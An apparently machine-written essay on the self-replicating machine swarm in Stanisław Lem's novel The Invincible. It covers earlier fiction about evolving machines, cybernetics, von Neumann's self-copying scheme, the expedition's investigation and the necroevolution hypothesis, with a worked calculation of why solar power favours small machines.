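# The machine swarm in Stanisław Lem's novel The Invincible

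## Evolving machines in science and fiction before 1964

*The Invincible* (*Niezwyciężony*) is a science fiction novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006). It ran as a newspaper serial in 1963 and came out as a book in 1964. A heavily armed starship, the Invincible, lands on the desert planet Regis III to find out what happened to its sister ship, the Condor, which lost contact soon after landing. The Condor's crew are dead, killed by a population of tiny metal machines called flies, each nearly harmless alone. Under threat, the flies assemble into a cloud that moves as one body and produces electromagnetic fields strong enough to erase a person's memory. As far as the expedition's scientists can tell, nothing in the cloud thinks or plans. They come to believe that the flies evolved over millions of years from robots that an alien ship left behind. The humans attack with their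 strongest weapons, fail, and decide to leave the planet to the machines.

The idea of evolving machines was already a hundred years old when Lem published *The Invincible* in 1964. Most earlier writers on the subject expected the winning machines to be cleverer than human beings, but Lem's flies win with hardly any intelligence. The theory of evolution allows for this, and the reason is easiest to see in the theory's simplest form.

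### What selection needs

Darwinian evolution starts from a replicator, which is anything that copies itself, or that something else copies, and whose variations pass to the copies. A gene is a replicator, and so is a chain letter that people copy by hand. The biologist Richard Dawkins brought the word into use in 1976, so the writers below did not have it. Through selection, variants that leave more copies become more common. Selection requires that individuals differ from one another (variation), that a copy resemble its own parent more than it resembles the rest of the population (inheritance), and that the differences affect how many copies an individual leaves.

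A hypothetical population starts with a hundred machines that build copies of themselves out of scrap metal and then wear out. Ninety-nine of them get two copies out of their share of the scrap. One is smaller because of some fault in its making, and gets three copies out of the same amount. If small machines build small machines, they make up more than half of the population after twelve rounds of copying and about 97 per cent after twenty. Without inheritance, one copy in a hundred comes out small no matter which machine built it. The small machines still leave more copies, but their share stays at about one in a hundred.

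Nobody in this example prefers small machines, and the machines need not know anything. Intelligence is not one of the three conditions. A more intelligent variant becomes more common only where its intelligence leads to more copies, and that gain must outweigh the metal and energy its thinking parts use.

### From Butler's letter to "Second Variety"

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the idea of machine evolution to Samuel Butler, a young Englishman working in New Zealand. Within four years of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863, under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler pointed out that machines had developed far faster than animals or plants ever had, and he concluded that people were creating their own successors. Without feelings, the machines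 would eventually surpass the best and wisest of men, and people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. He did not think this would be so bad, because the machines would still depend on people to feed them, mend them and build their offspring, and so would probably treat them well. He did allow that machines might one day acquire reproductive organs of their own.

In his novel *Erewhon* (1872) Butler dropped the idea that a machine must reproduce alone to count as reproducing. Flowers need bees to carry their pollen, and most ants in a colony leave the breeding to others. Machines, he argued, likewise breed through other machines, with people helping because they benefit. Selection happens through the market, as buyers and manufacturers put enormous labour into making machines breed better, and the improvements accumulate from one generation to the next. Butler had become gloomier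 by then. He compared the machines to parasites that feed on the human preference for material comfort, and worried that the human body would waste away once machines had evened out the differences in people's strength.

The machines in *Erewhon* need to be much less clever than those in the letter of 1863, because a parasite can flourish at its host's expense without being cleverer, as long as the host keeps helping. This idea is closer to Lem than anything in the letter, although Butler's machines still grow more and more complex, while Lem's flies are small and simple.

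Alfred Marshall, who later became one of the founders of neoclassical economics, came closest to the mechanism. In about 1867 he read a paper called "Ye Machine" to the Grote Club, a Cambridge discussion society. "Ye Machine" describes what would now count as a robot, with sensors, moving parts and a brain made of wheels. Whenever two wheels turn at the same moment, the band between them tightens, so the machine learns by association: movements that have once gone together tend to go together again. Marshall then supposed that the machine could make others like itself, that these descendants would vary slightly by accident, and that the ones best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and stay active longest. He remarked that natural selection involves "only purely mechanical agencies".

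Marshall's paper includes both variation and inheritance. It only implies the third condition, since a machine that runs for longer becomes more common in the population only if it also builds more copies in the extra time. Marshall's whole subject was intelligence. He wanted to know how much of the human mind a mechanism could account for, and inherited instinct was one more way for his machine to become capable. Only a few people heard the paper, and it was not printed until 1994, so it cannot have reached Lem or the magazine writers of the twentieth century.

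Many of those writers took up the theme after American science fiction magazines appeared in the 1920s. In "The Last Evolution" (1932) by John W. Campbell, also an influential editor, people and intelligent machines live together peacefully, and human creativity complements the machines' logic. When invaders arrive from another solar system, the machines design a super-intelligent machine, which designs a better one, and so on until the last in the series drives the invaders off. By then humans are extinct, and the last two have died consoled by the thought that evolution will continue without them.

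Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) takes place at the end of a long war between East and West. The West has built killer robots that repair and manufacture themselves, and has left them to multiply unattended because they have become too dangerous to approach. The robots begin to design new kinds of offspring that look more and more human, and one character wonders whether he is watching the start of the species that will come after man.

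In both stories "evolution" mostly means redesign rather than selection. A designer can foresee a fault and correct it before building anything, and can skip intermediate models that would not have worked. Selection only multiplies the existing variants that happen to leave more copies. If machines improve by designing their successors, each generation has to be clever enough to design the next, so the intelligence of the later machines depends on intelligence the writer assumed at the start.

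Two less famous magazine stories resemble Lem's plot more closely. In Laurence Manning's "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933), explorers discover alien robots that have lived in caverns under the Earth since their spaceship was damaged tens of thousands of years earlier. In Robert Moore Williams's "Robots Return" (1938), three robots visit Earth to learn where their kind came from. Humans had built their ancestors and taken them along when they fled a dying Earth. The humans died on the way, and the robots settled on a distant world, where they reproduced and evolved. The stranded machine that outlives its makers was thus already a stock situation a generation before *The Invincible*. But the robots in both stories have humanlike minds. Manning's are amused by human vanity, and Williams's are curious about their origins. Taylor and Dorin name takeover by more intelligent machines as the most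 prominent theme in everything they read. They searched mainly in English and end their review in the 1950s, so their list may well omit a Polish or Russian forerunner of Lem.

### Feedback

Lem came to the subject through cybernetics, the study of control and communication in complex systems. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book, taking the word from the Greek for "helmsman". Majewski (2018), in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, describes how it grew out of the wartime problem of calculating trajectories for gunnery, and out of seminars at Harvard where Wiener met engineers, biologists and doctors. They noticed that the same formulae fitted certain processes in calculating machines and in the human nervous system.

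The most important of these processes was feedback, in which the result of a system's action returns to the system as an input. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a set value, and switches the heater on or off to reduce the difference. It then measures the new temperature. If the correction comes too late or is too strong, the system overshoots, corrects in the other direction, and overshoots again. Machines oscillate in this way, and so do human limbs in some movement disorders. Majewski gives Parkinson's disease as an example.

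In 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the Homeostat, a physical model of homeostasis, the balance that a living body maintains while its surroundings change. It had four linked electrical units, each with a needle that had to remain within limits. When a needle strayed too far, a switch kept changing that unit's settings, in effect at random, until all the needles came to rest. The Homeostat could recover its balance even after Ashby had tampered with its wiring, although no part of it contained a plan for doing so.

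Lem, who had trained in medicine, encountered this work in Kraków, in a seminar that Mieczysław Choynowski ran for research assistants at the Jagiellonian University. Polish scholars badly lacked books after the war, and Choynowski had written to scientific institutions in the United States and Canada to ask for them. Lem learned to read English by working slowly through Wiener's *Cybernetics* with a dictionary. His *Dialogues* (1957) came out of his enthusiasm for cybernetics. A reader of Wiener and Ashby had no reason to suppose that a machine had a mind just because it held its course against disturbances or regained its balance by blind trial. The older stories of evolving machines had no such examples to draw on.

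### A machine that copies itself

The storytellers had also skipped the question of whether a machine can build another machine as complicated as itself. The answer is not obvious, since a factory is normally more complicated than its products. A machine that works from a complete plan of itself would also seem to need a plan of that plan inside it, then a plan of that one, and so on without end.

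The mathematician John von Neumann, who had taken part in Wiener's seminars, solved the problem in lectures of the late 1940s. He divided the machine into parts. A constructor, A, reads a description and builds whatever it describes. A copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it. A controller, C, first makes A build, then makes B copy, and then places the copy inside the new machine and releases it. Let φ(X) stand for the description of a machine X, and give the whole assembly the description of itself:

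(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

A reads the description and builds a second A + B + C. B copies the description, φ(A + B + C), and C joins the two to complete the second machine. This avoids the endless series of plans, because the description covers only A, B and C and does not have to describe itself. The machine uses the description twice, as instructions to carry out and as a text to copy.

The same arrangement allows inheritance. Suppose the machine has another part, D, which does some other work and is included in the description. An accidental change to the description of D alters the offspring's D, and the offspring's copier duplicates the altered description, so later generations inherit the change. If D itself is damaged but its description is intact, the offspring do not inherit the damage. A change to the description of A, B or C usually produces a machine that cannot copy itself,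 which ends the line. This scheme provided a mechanism for Marshall's guess about machine descendants that "vary slightly". Living cells use their DNA in both ways, translating it into proteins and copying it, though von Neumann had worked out his scheme before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953.

Von Neumann's result was in logic, and it left open where a real machine would find its parts and energy. At one stage he imagined the parts floating on a lake. The literary critic Hayles mentions the lake in *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, her foreword to the 2020 edition of the novel, and observes that Lem was no more interested in the engineering. Lem postulates that the automata on Regis III could manufacture themselves with modifications, but doesn't explain how. On her reading, he was interested in what would win a competition among such machines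 and why, and his answer was small machines that live on sunlight and need very little of it, with superior intellect playing no part.

### *Summa Technologiae* and the novel

Lem published *Summa Technologiae*, a long non-fiction book about the future of technology, in the same year as the book edition of *The Invincible*. SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław* describes it as the key to his fiction. One chapter, "Two Evolutions", compares the development of technology with the development of life. In *Evolution is not all that*, the book's English translator, Zylinska, stresses how little purpose Lem saw in either. He thought evolution had no plan and moved in jumps, with many false starts and dead ends. In the closing chapter, "A Lampoon of Evolution", he reviews its designs as an irritated engineer might and finds them short-sighted and illogical. Evolution had been a politically dangerous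 topic for Lem when he was young. His early essays on scientific method brought him into conflict with official Soviet support for Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and taught that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life.

*Summa* also contains the older expectation about intelligent machines. In *Modele ewolucji u Lema*, the Polish critic Jarzębski (2006) reconstructs from *Summa* a single story in which the cosmos evolves first, then life, then reason. Humans move reason into machines, which serve it better. Reason then becomes independent of its makers and grows almost without limit, first in larger machines, then in networks of them, and finally in the matter of whole galaxies. The outline resembles Butler's and Campbell's. Jarzębski considers it a weakness that people have so little to do after a certain point.

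A process without a plan need not produce reason, and Lem had been moving towards that idea in his fiction for some time. Jarzębski reads Lem's first novels as presenting history as progress from superstition to reason. In *Eden* (1959), the visiting astronauts first try to protect the inhabitants of a planet from a massacre, then give up intervening and leave, having learned that not every society develops in the same way. Lem goes further in *The Invincible*, where the winning side does not reason at all.

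The novel only partly illustrates the treatise. In about 1962, according to a letter cited by Kukulak (2018) in *Cztery katastrofy i dwie ewolucje*, Lem was writing it "out of despair and duty" and not for pleasure. His essays absorbed him more, but he doubted that anyone would print them, and another traditional science fiction novel meant certain income. Kukulak also points out that the novel departs from Lem's own theory. In *Summa*, Lem says he does not believe evolution elsewhere would repeat the course it took on Earth. Yet the extinct animals of Regis III, which the expedition knows from their bones, had a history much like that of Earth's animals, including great reptiles and a mass extinction. Kukulak thinks Lem deliberately borrowed from Earth here so that he could save his invention for the machines. This is plausible, given how much more thought went into the flies.

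### Editions and translations

*Gazeta Białostocka*, a regional newspaper in north-eastern Poland, serialised the novel in 1963. The following year the Polish Ministry of National Defence's publishing house in Warsaw issued it as the title piece of a collection, with four stories about Lem's space traveller Ijon Tichy and one other story. The house was one of Lem's regular publishers, so the fighting in the book need not explain the choice. It had already published *The Investigation* (1959) and *Solaris* (1961), according to SF Encyclopedia.

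Wendayne Ackerman translated the novel into English from a German version rather than the Polish original, and Seabury Press in New York published her translation in 1973. The East Berlin firm Volk und Welt had published the German version, *Der Unbesiegbare*, in 1967, according to Author Wars' *The Invincible*, a catalogue entry for the 1976 Penguin paperback.

Bill Johnston made the first English translation directly from the Polish. Some reference works date it to 2006, which is probably a mistake, and others to 2020, when it was reissued. Lem.wiki's *Invincible English Pro Auctore 2014* lists the translation, with an ISBN, as an e-book published by Pro Auctore in Kraków in 2014, and the official Lem website, Lem.pl, announced an e-book as the first translation from the original. Wilson (2020) explains in *The File on Lem* that Johnston translated the novel for a Polish-published set directed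 by Lem's son Tomasz, and that MIT Press later took over the set. He dates the Polish set only "a couple of years" before 2020, which is a little late for the e-book but may fit the printed volumes. Penguin Random House lists the MIT Press paperback under 18 February 2020.

The wording supports this, because the novel's opening in Lem.pl's *The Invincible* differs by only one preposition from the MIT Press opening that Wilson quotes. The ship crosses a quadrant "on" the very edge of a star cluster in Lem.pl's text and "at" the very edge in the MIT Press edition. *The Invincible* therefore has two English versions, Ackerman's of 1973 and Johnston's of 2014, which most readers now own in the 2020 edition. Where the two disagree about an event in the story, Johnston's is more reliable, because Ackerman did not work from Lem's Polish.

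## How the expedition finds out what destroyed the Condor

When the Invincible lands, its crew know very little about what happened to the Condor. In their last intelligible message, the Condor's crew reported a safe landing on a desert planet and said they were going out near the equator under the fleet's second grade of precaution. Forty hours later, a relay station picked up pulses that sounded like Morse code but made no sense, and then strange noises that were repeated several times. A colleague, Haertel, compared them to the screeching of cats having their tails pulled. The novel's opening chapter makes clear that nobody sent an SOS, so the fan wiki TV Tropes is wrong to say that the ship sent a distress signal.

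The chapter gives nearly the same facts in Roswitha Dietrich's German translation, Lem's *Der Unbesiegbare* (2013), and Adriana Duarte's Portuguese one, Lem's *Invencível* (2024). The sources differ on some details that don't affect the inquiry. The Condor has a crew of a hundred in the German and eighty in the Portuguese. The critic Peter Swirski, in *Errare Humanum Est* (2015), counts eight years since the Condor disappeared, but in both translations its last signal reached the home base only about a year before the landing.

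### The landing

The novel follows events through the eyes of Rohan, the navigator. He expects the normal landing procedure, but Horpach, the commander, orders the third grade of precaution instead. Rohan would rather not tell the men, who want to walk on firm ground after months in space. Thirty-ton robots crawl down a ramp, form a ring around the ship and bury themselves in the sand until only their emitters show. Together they raise an invisible dome of force. The gauges in the control room stand at zero, which means that nothing is trying to break through.

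Horpach admits that he does not know what they are dealing with, but these precautions are meant for an attacker that tries to force its way in from outside. The dome lets gases through, so Rohan can feel the wind in his hair while he stands inside. When he throws a handful of sand at the dome, the grains stop in mid-air and trickle straight down.

Rohan takes the first samples with two crewmen and a robot. The air is 78 per cent nitrogen, 16 per cent oxygen, 4 per cent methane and 2 per cent argon, with practically no radioactivity. He considers radiation poisoning but drops the idea, since the Condor's automatic sensors would have sounded an alarm even if nobody had run the tests. The amount of oxygen astonishes him and makes him think of another kind of accident. Homesick men on other planets have sometimes poisoned themselves by taking off their masks because the air seemed so fresh.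 But such accidents affect one or two men, not a whole crew.

In *Majówka nawigatora Rohana, czyli o błędach Stanisława Lema*, an essay on Lem's technical mistakes, the science fiction writer Marek Oramus (2006) thinks the Invincible's crew are careless here. They wear only oxygen masks, although an unknown microbe could get in through a scratch or the lining of an eyelid. He would have put them in full suits. The criticism is fair, and their reasoning is careless too. Horpach says the planet has no spores, bacteria, fungi or viruses, then immediately adds that the laboratory still has to test the samples. No infection appears in the story, but at this point Horpach has no good grounds for ruling one out.

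### Bare land and a living sea

On Earth, plants and microbes produce nearly all the free oxygen, and rocks slowly use it up. Air with sixteen per cent oxygen above a bare desert therefore points to life somewhere on Regis III. Rohan suggests another continent. Horpach doubts it, because sunlight is weak away from the equator and the polar ice must be eight or ten kilometres thick. He thinks the ocean is more likely, and asks why life never came out of the water. He suggests that perhaps it evolved in some special way and cannot survive drying out. He adds that this would explain the oxygen but not what happened to the Condor.

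Rohan then proposes a civilisation on the sea floor. Horpach calls this nonsense. He argues that Tressor, who led the Condor, was no more stupid than they are and would not have lost to sea creatures. He adds that intelligent sea creatures would have conquered the land first, in water-filled suits if necessary.

The expedition needs more evidence, but it is hard to get. Regis III is as big as Mars, so its surface is about as large as all the dry land on Earth. The sand contains so much iron oxide that metal detectors cannot find a lost ship in it. Photographing the whole planet from orbit would take about a month.

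The next clues come from the ocean. Swirski relates that it teems with life, but only below 150 yards. The fish can sense tiny changes in the magnetic field, which they use to dodge the crew's probes. The evolutionists on board suppose that some unknown factor keeps life off the land. This is the best idea anyone has had so far, because it leaves the cause open. Bones show that the planet once had land animals, so its life could evidently stand dry air. The evolutionists' idea allows for this, but Horpach's suggestion does not.

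One puzzle about the planet does not help explain the Condor's destruction. Horpach points out that the air on Regis III should be explosive because it contains both oxygen and methane. According to TV Tropes, the scientists answer that the methane there has a different bond energy, but methane has the same bonds everywhere. Lem did not need this explanation, since methane in air does not ignite until it makes up roughly 5 per cent of the mixture.

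### The "city"

One of the expedition's satellites then finds what look like the ruins of a city. Crew members inspect the structures on the ground and find that they are metal and geometrically regular. The structures do not resemble any settlement on Earth, and hardly look like buildings or machines, but the crew are sure they are artificial and soon guess that the extinct civilisation of the star Zeta Lyrae made them.

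The guess is partly right, because Lauda's hypothesis also begins with a ship from that civilisation. But the word "city" is misleading, because it implies inhabitants who might have had a reason to attack the Condor, and the crew find none. They learn hardly anything new about the Condor.

### Inside the Condor

According to the publisher's summary in the German edition, the searchers find the Condor undamaged but without survivors, with enough food, water and oxygen on board for many months. The rooms look as if a horde of savages had lived in them. Tools, books, personal belongings and bodies lie all over the ship and the ground outside.

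Swirski notes that something unknown has pitted the Condor's very tough hull, so the ship is not completely undamaged. The pits look as if a weapon made them. But on the first day Rohan had noticed meteorite holes in the Invincible's own armour, and dull patches that a strong acid might have eaten, so pits alone would not prove an attack.

The unbroken hull and untouched stores count against an enemy attack, which is still the obvious explanation. The Condor belonged to the same class as the Invincible and could turn a mountain range to dust. Anyone strong enough to defeat it in battle would probably have broken the hull open, and anyone who wanted the ship or its stores would have taken them. A poison could have killed the crew and left the ship and stores intact, but it would not so easily explain why the crew had wrecked their own quarters, and the air tests had found no sign of one.

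Mass insanity fits the wreckage better, but it is mostly a label for what the searchers have seen. They would still have to explain why eighty or a hundred trained men all went mad within two days of sending a calm and orderly report.

### The man without a memory

The crew learn what destroyed the Condor when they find one of the Invincible's own men alive but with his memory gone. His loss goes much deeper than ordinary amnesia, in which people forget names and events but can usually still talk and use a spoon. Hayles describes the victims as reduced to infancy, and a survivor has to relearn even the most basic things.

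The crew's memory loss explains the state of the Condor. Men with the minds of infants would pull things off shelves and throw them about. They could starve beside full stores because they would not know what a tin was or how to open one. They could not call for help. The meaningless Morse may have come from a man playing with the key, and Haertel's "cats" may have been human voices, though the opening chapter leaves both unexplained. "Insanity" was a poor description, since the men had lost their knowledge as well as their judgement.

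None of this identifies the cause. The crew know about the flies, which Swirski lists among the early mysteries of the planet, but a single fly is nearly harmless and seems an unlikely cause of a starship's destruction. Then the cloud attacks a party led by Regnar, and four of its members go missing. The crew now have to take the flies seriously, and Horpach will not leave Regis III until he knows what has happened to the missing men.

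| Clue | First reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless signals from the Condor | None that made sense | Men without memory at the transmitter (probable) |
| Oxygen above a bare desert | Sea life that cannot bear to dry out | Sea life that the flies keep off the land |
| Fish that sense magnetism | No obvious use | A means of avoiding the flies |
| The metal "city" | Ruins of a civilisation | Remains of machines that lost out to the flies |
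| Wrecked rooms beside full stores | An attack, poison or mass insanity | Loss of memory |

### Looking for someone to blame

Whenever the crew look for a cause outside their own ranks, they assume that intelligent beings are responsible. They imagine a people under the sea, then the builders of a city, then an enemy with unknown weapons. Intelligent killers would need a motive, so the full stores are baffling, because whoever killed the Condor's men had gained nothing by it.

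When the crew cannot find an enemy, they turn to poison and insanity as the only other possibilities. This is a natural way for a ship's crew to think, because on Earth hardly anything destroys a warship except an enemy, an accident or the sailors' own mistakes. Their explanations leave out an organised attack that nobody intends. Such attacks do happen, as when many kinds of cell in a patient's immune system work together, without any intention, to attack a transplanted kidney.

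Looking for an enemy was useful, because an enemy with a motive ought to loot, occupy or negotiate, and the crew could check whether anyone had done so. But the habit of assuming a motive is hard to drop, even for someone who has read the whole novel. Jarosław Bałdyga (2018), in *Bariery kontaktu z przedstawicielami życia pozaziemskiego w twórczości Stanisława Lema*, a thesis on Lem's aliens, argues that the sea creatures are in the novel only to set a puzzle. They interest the crew because they stay in the water, which draws attention to what rules the land. This explains the sea creatures well, but Bałdyga also describes the machines as aggressive and hostile to all biological life, which credits them with an attitude they do not have.

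### Swirski's reading, and a test of it

Swirski thinks the crew's errors are part of what the novel is about. In his view, people cannot avoid picturing the world in human terms, and those terms are inadequate. To show this, he says, Lem dramatises a typical scientific investigation of something unknown, so his subject includes "problems of inquiry itself". Swirski similarly argues in a later essay, *The Cassandra Syndrome, or How Not to Be a Prophet* (2022), that Lem cared more about the conceptual limits of science than about prediction. *The Possibility of Community*, an article on the novel and its world, also takes the investigation as a metaphor for getting to know something.

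Bałdyga thinks the novel is less about knowledge than about what kinds of being can exist. He points out that the crew's theories grow fuller and more rational as the story goes on, which fits poorly with reading the novel as a story about how inquiry fails.

One way to test Swirski's view is to ask, for each of the crew's mistakes, whether an investigator from a very different species would have made it given the same evidence. If so, the crew made the mistake because they lacked data, and if not, partly because they were human.

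The crew made several of their mistakes because they lacked data. They had found oxygen above a desert and had not yet seen the bones of land animals, so it was sensible to guess that the planet's life could not survive drying out. Poison was also a reasonable guess, since any investigator would want to rule it out after finding so many bodies in one place. The crew could not have known what the fishes' magnetic sense was for until they learned that the flies produce electromagnetic fields. A lack of data only partly explains the mistake about insanity. They had no living victim to examine, but they also looked at a mess that infants might have made and thought of savages and madmen.

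A species that had never built a city would have recorded the "city" only as some regular metal structures.

In the opening chapter, Rohan raises the possibility of an underwater civilisation. The idea is far-fetched, but it at least imagines intelligence in an unfamiliar place. Horpach replies that any such creatures would have set out to conquer the land before doing anything else, which is the most human-centred reasoning in the chapter. He is right that no sea people destroyed the Condor, but his argument is bad because it assumes that rational beings expand into whatever territory they can reach, as the fleet he serves has done.

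Swirski is right that human ways of thinking mislead the crew when they ask who destroyed the Condor and why. Their mistakes about the empty land, and most of their mistakes about how the men died, have more ordinary causes. The text gives less support to his claim that such thinking is inevitable. The evolutionists speak of an unknown factor without treating it as a person, and one of the expedition's scientists soon proposes a cause that has no mind. MIT Press, introducing Hayles's foreword, writes that Lem confronts his characters with a problem just beyond analytical reach. That may be true of what they should do about the cloud, but they prove well able to work out what happened to the Condor's crew.

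A more open-minded crew might not have solved the case much sooner, because the decisive evidence was a living man who had lost his memory, and they could hardly have obtained it until the flies injured somebody. If they had assumed less about enemies, they might have taken the flies seriously earlier, but they would still have had to guess that flies so weak individually could be deadly in large numbers.

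*Not Welcome Here* (2023), an essay on *The Invincible* and Lem's later novel *Fiasco*, suggests why the crew learn as much as they do. It finds a narrow, human-centred idea of mind in both books, but treats engineering and the range of designs open to evolution as reliable starting points for reasoning. A machine needs energy and materials on any planet, whoever made it, so the crew can work out a good deal about the machines of Regis III without knowing whether anyone is there or what they want.

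## Lauda's hypothesis: how abandoned robots became a swarm

The crew now know that the flies destroyed the Condor, but not how a desert planet came to have flies. Dr Lauda, one of the expedition's scientists, suggests that a ship from another star lost its crew on Regis III millions of years ago, and that the flies are remote descendants of its surviving robots. If he is right, nobody designed the flies or sent them to attack anyone. Lauda infers this history from a few traces, and some stages have much better support than others.

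### From a scout ship to the flies

Lauda's hypothesis begins with the Lyrans, the extinct people of the star Zeta Lyrae, which the novel places sixteen light years from Regis III. Kukulak has collected the little the novel tells about them. Their astrophysicists foresaw that their sun would explode, so they had good reason to look for another home. In a passage that Bałdyga quotes from the novel, Lauda asks his listener to suppose that a Lyran scout ship landed and that some accident, perhaps a reactor explosion, killed everyone on board. In his account, only the robots were left, and they climbed out of the wreck.

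Lauda's hypothesis is mostly conjecture. The best evidence that the robots came from elsewhere is that the planet seems to have had no native species able to build them. The expedition digs up the bones of great reptiles but no mammals, and so nothing like an ape. An intelligent reptile is possible, but a foreign origin is more likely, and the Lyrans lived close by. The astronomy is also doubtful. Kukulak points out that the real Zeta Lyrae contains two stars, neither of which could be the remnant of a supernova. He thinks Lem did not check, because Lem was interested in the Lyrans only as makers of robots. The hypothesis depends little on the Lyrans, since it only needs a crew that died and left working robots behind.

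Lauda calls the robots highly specialised homeostatic mechanisms. Like Ashby's Homeostat, they could keep themselves within working limits while their surroundings changed. But a machine that only maintains itself does not evolve, because it has no descendants, so the robots must also have built others like themselves. The evidence is that small machines with moving parts wear out, yet Regis III still has enormous numbers of flies. Something on the planet must be making them, though not necessarily the flies themselves, and the first robots may have needed a factory.

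The next stage, in which the machines displace the planet's land life, has the best support. According to Kukulak, the scientists think that a nearby supernova probably killed the great reptiles, and that new kinds of animals then spread over the land. Those animals have also disappeared. The scientists also find a buried layer of metal fragments, and Lauda proposes that these are the remains of generations of machines. The scientists had first suspected that an iron meteorite fell and killed everything on land.

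The machine hypothesis explains more than the meteorite hypothesis. An impact large enough to wipe out all land life would also have done great damage in the sea, and life would have had millions of years to spread over the land again, as it did after the supernova. Machines still active on land would prevent this. If they run on sunlight, they would also work badly in deep water, where the fish live. But the depth raises a new problem, because anything that makes oxygen there has very little light.

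The fishes' ability to sense magnetic fields is weaker evidence than it seems. In the novel, they acquired it during their long struggle with the machines. But Kukulak notes that Lem took the idea from fish on Earth, whose sensitivity to such fields he mentions in *Summa*. Those fish have the ability without ever having encountered such machines.

Lauda's hypothesis can also explain why the flies have a weapon that works on people they have never encountered. In Kukulak's view, the native animals must have had a central nervous system like that of vertebrates on Earth, because otherwise the flies' ability to disable the invaders would make no sense. The fields that erase human memory would then have evolved against animals with similar brains. But those animals died out long ago, and populations often lose an organ that takes a lot of energy to maintain once it has no use, as cave fish have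 lost their eyes. The flies would have kept their weapon only if it still helped them, perhaps against other machines.

The machines could have wiped out plants and animals without hating or hunting them, although Kukulak speaks of extermination. A machine that spreads itself out in the sun also shades the plants beneath it, and animals starve once the plants are gone.

The machines also competed with one another. Lauda supposes that they split into a rooted line and a mobile one, because the expedition has found both sorts. The metal "city" is the remains of large rooted machines, the bushes are rooted machines that survived, and the flies belong to the mobile line. It is uncertain whether the two lines had a common ancestor, because a ship with highly specialised robots may have carried several kinds from the start.

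In a second passage that Bałdyga quotes, Lauda explains why the surviving machines are so simple. He supposes that some machines were intellectually advanced but died out, perhaps because they were large and needed a lot of energy, and that less intelligent machines outcompeted them by using less. The ruins and buried metal show that large machines died out. Kukulak adds that the "cities" died for lack of sunlight, which he connects with a cooling climate. But nobody can tell from the remains how intelligent the machines were, so there is no similar evidence that the more intelligent ones died out.

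The Lyrans could also have built tiny machines from the start, and these could have outlasted the big ones rather than evolving from them. Remains that became steadily smaller from the older layers to the younger would strongly support Lauda's hypothesis, but a single layer of fragments fits either explanation.

### Necroevolution

The novel calls this evolution among nonliving things necroevolution, from the Greek word for "dead". Its products on Regis III make up the necrosphere.

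The machines in the novel are dead, but their evolution is real. Hayles describes a later dispute among researchers in artificial life, a field that Christopher Langton named in 1986, about whether evolving programs are alive or merely simulate life. Lauda does not have to settle that question, because none of the conditions for selection requires life.

The hypothesis doesn't require an implausible amount of time either. In the example of the hundred scrap-metal machines, the better variant took over within about twenty rounds of copying. Machines that took a year to build a copy would go through a million generations in a million years. Kukulak writes more loosely of centuries, which would be a short time for so much change and a very short time for a layer of metal to be buried.

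Both of the main ideas existed before Lem used them. Kukulak finds alien societies like swarms or anthills in earlier Western science fiction, and self-copying machines in von Neumann's work and Dick's stories. He thinks Lem was original in combining the two and letting the machines evolve by the rules of biology, with types competing and small machines tending to outlast large ones. That tendency needs an explanation, since a long line of organisms on Earth has become larger.

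### Why sunlight favours small machines

Hayles attributes the advantage of small machines to solar power, since a smaller machine needs less energy. That is true, but a smaller machine also catches less light. Its advantage therefore depends on how much power it catches for each kilogram it has to run, repair and eventually replace.

A cube makes the calculation easy. The example is only an illustration and does not come from the novel. Let the cube have side L and density ρ, and let one face point at a sun that delivers S watts per square metre. It catches S × L² watts and has a mass of ρ × L³ kilograms, so that

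power per kilogram = (S × L²) / (ρ × L³) = S / (ρ × L)

Halving the side therefore doubles the power available to each kilogram. The table uses 1,000 W/m² for S, roughly bright midday sun on Earth, and 5,000 kg/m³ for ρ, which is plausible for a metal machine with some empty space inside. It also gives the hours of full sun each cube would need to collect enough energy to extract its own weight of iron from iron oxide. The extraction takes at least about 7 million joules per kilogram of iron, and the sand of Regis III is full of iron oxide.

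| Side of cube | Sunlight caught | Mass | Power per kilogram | Full sun needed to extract its own weight of iron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1,000 W | 5,000 kg | 0.2 W/kg | About 9,700 hours |
| 1 cm | 0.1 W | 5 g | 20 W/kg | About 97 hours |
| 1 mm | 0.001 W | 5 mg | 200 W/kg | About 10 hours |

The largest cube needs more than a year of unbroken sunshine to collect the energy required to produce the metal in one copy of itself, and the smallest needs a long day. Real machines would take longer, because they waste some energy and use some for other tasks. The sun of Regis III may also provide less light, since the opening on Lem.pl describes it as "not much hotter than a regular red dwarf". But weaker light and inefficient solar cells reduce every cube's power in the same proportion, so the smallest still has a thousand times as much power per kilogram as the largest.

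By the same formula, a machine that needs p watts per kilogram can keep running only if its size L is less than S / (ρ × p). At 1 W/kg, about what a resting human body uses, the largest possible cube is 20 centimetres on a side. If the sunlight falls by half, the limit falls to 10 centimetres, and machines between the two sizes run down. Without any fighting, dimmer sunlight could therefore stop the big machines and leave the small ones running, which agrees with Kukulak's account of how the "cities" died.

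Solar power favours small size only in compact machines. Life on Earth has also run on sunlight for billions of years, and it has produced redwoods as well as microscopic algae. Trees can grow large because their leaves are thin. A flat sheet one millimetre thick catches as much power per kilogram as a one-millimetre cube, however wide the sheet is, because its thickness replaces L in the formula. Tall plants also have an advantage because they shade short ones.

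This may be why Regis III has two kinds of survivor. A machine with broad, thin surfaces needs a frame to hold them up and would be awkward to move, so that shape suits a machine rooted like a bush. A machine that travels does better if it is small and compact. It can also fly out of the shade, unlike a seedling under a redwood. The novel's "cities" would then have been the largest of the rooted machines, with frames that needed too much power when the light failed.

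The calculation would not apply to machines with another source of energy. Rohan later imagines "atomic mammoths" among the extinct types. A nuclear machine could be any size while it had fuel, but its descendants would need more uranium, which is much harder to find than sunlight.

### How small is too small

At night a solar machine must run on stored energy. Being small is not in itself a disadvantage, because a machine of any size that uses 1 W/kg needs 12 watt-hours per kilogram to last through a twelve-hour night.

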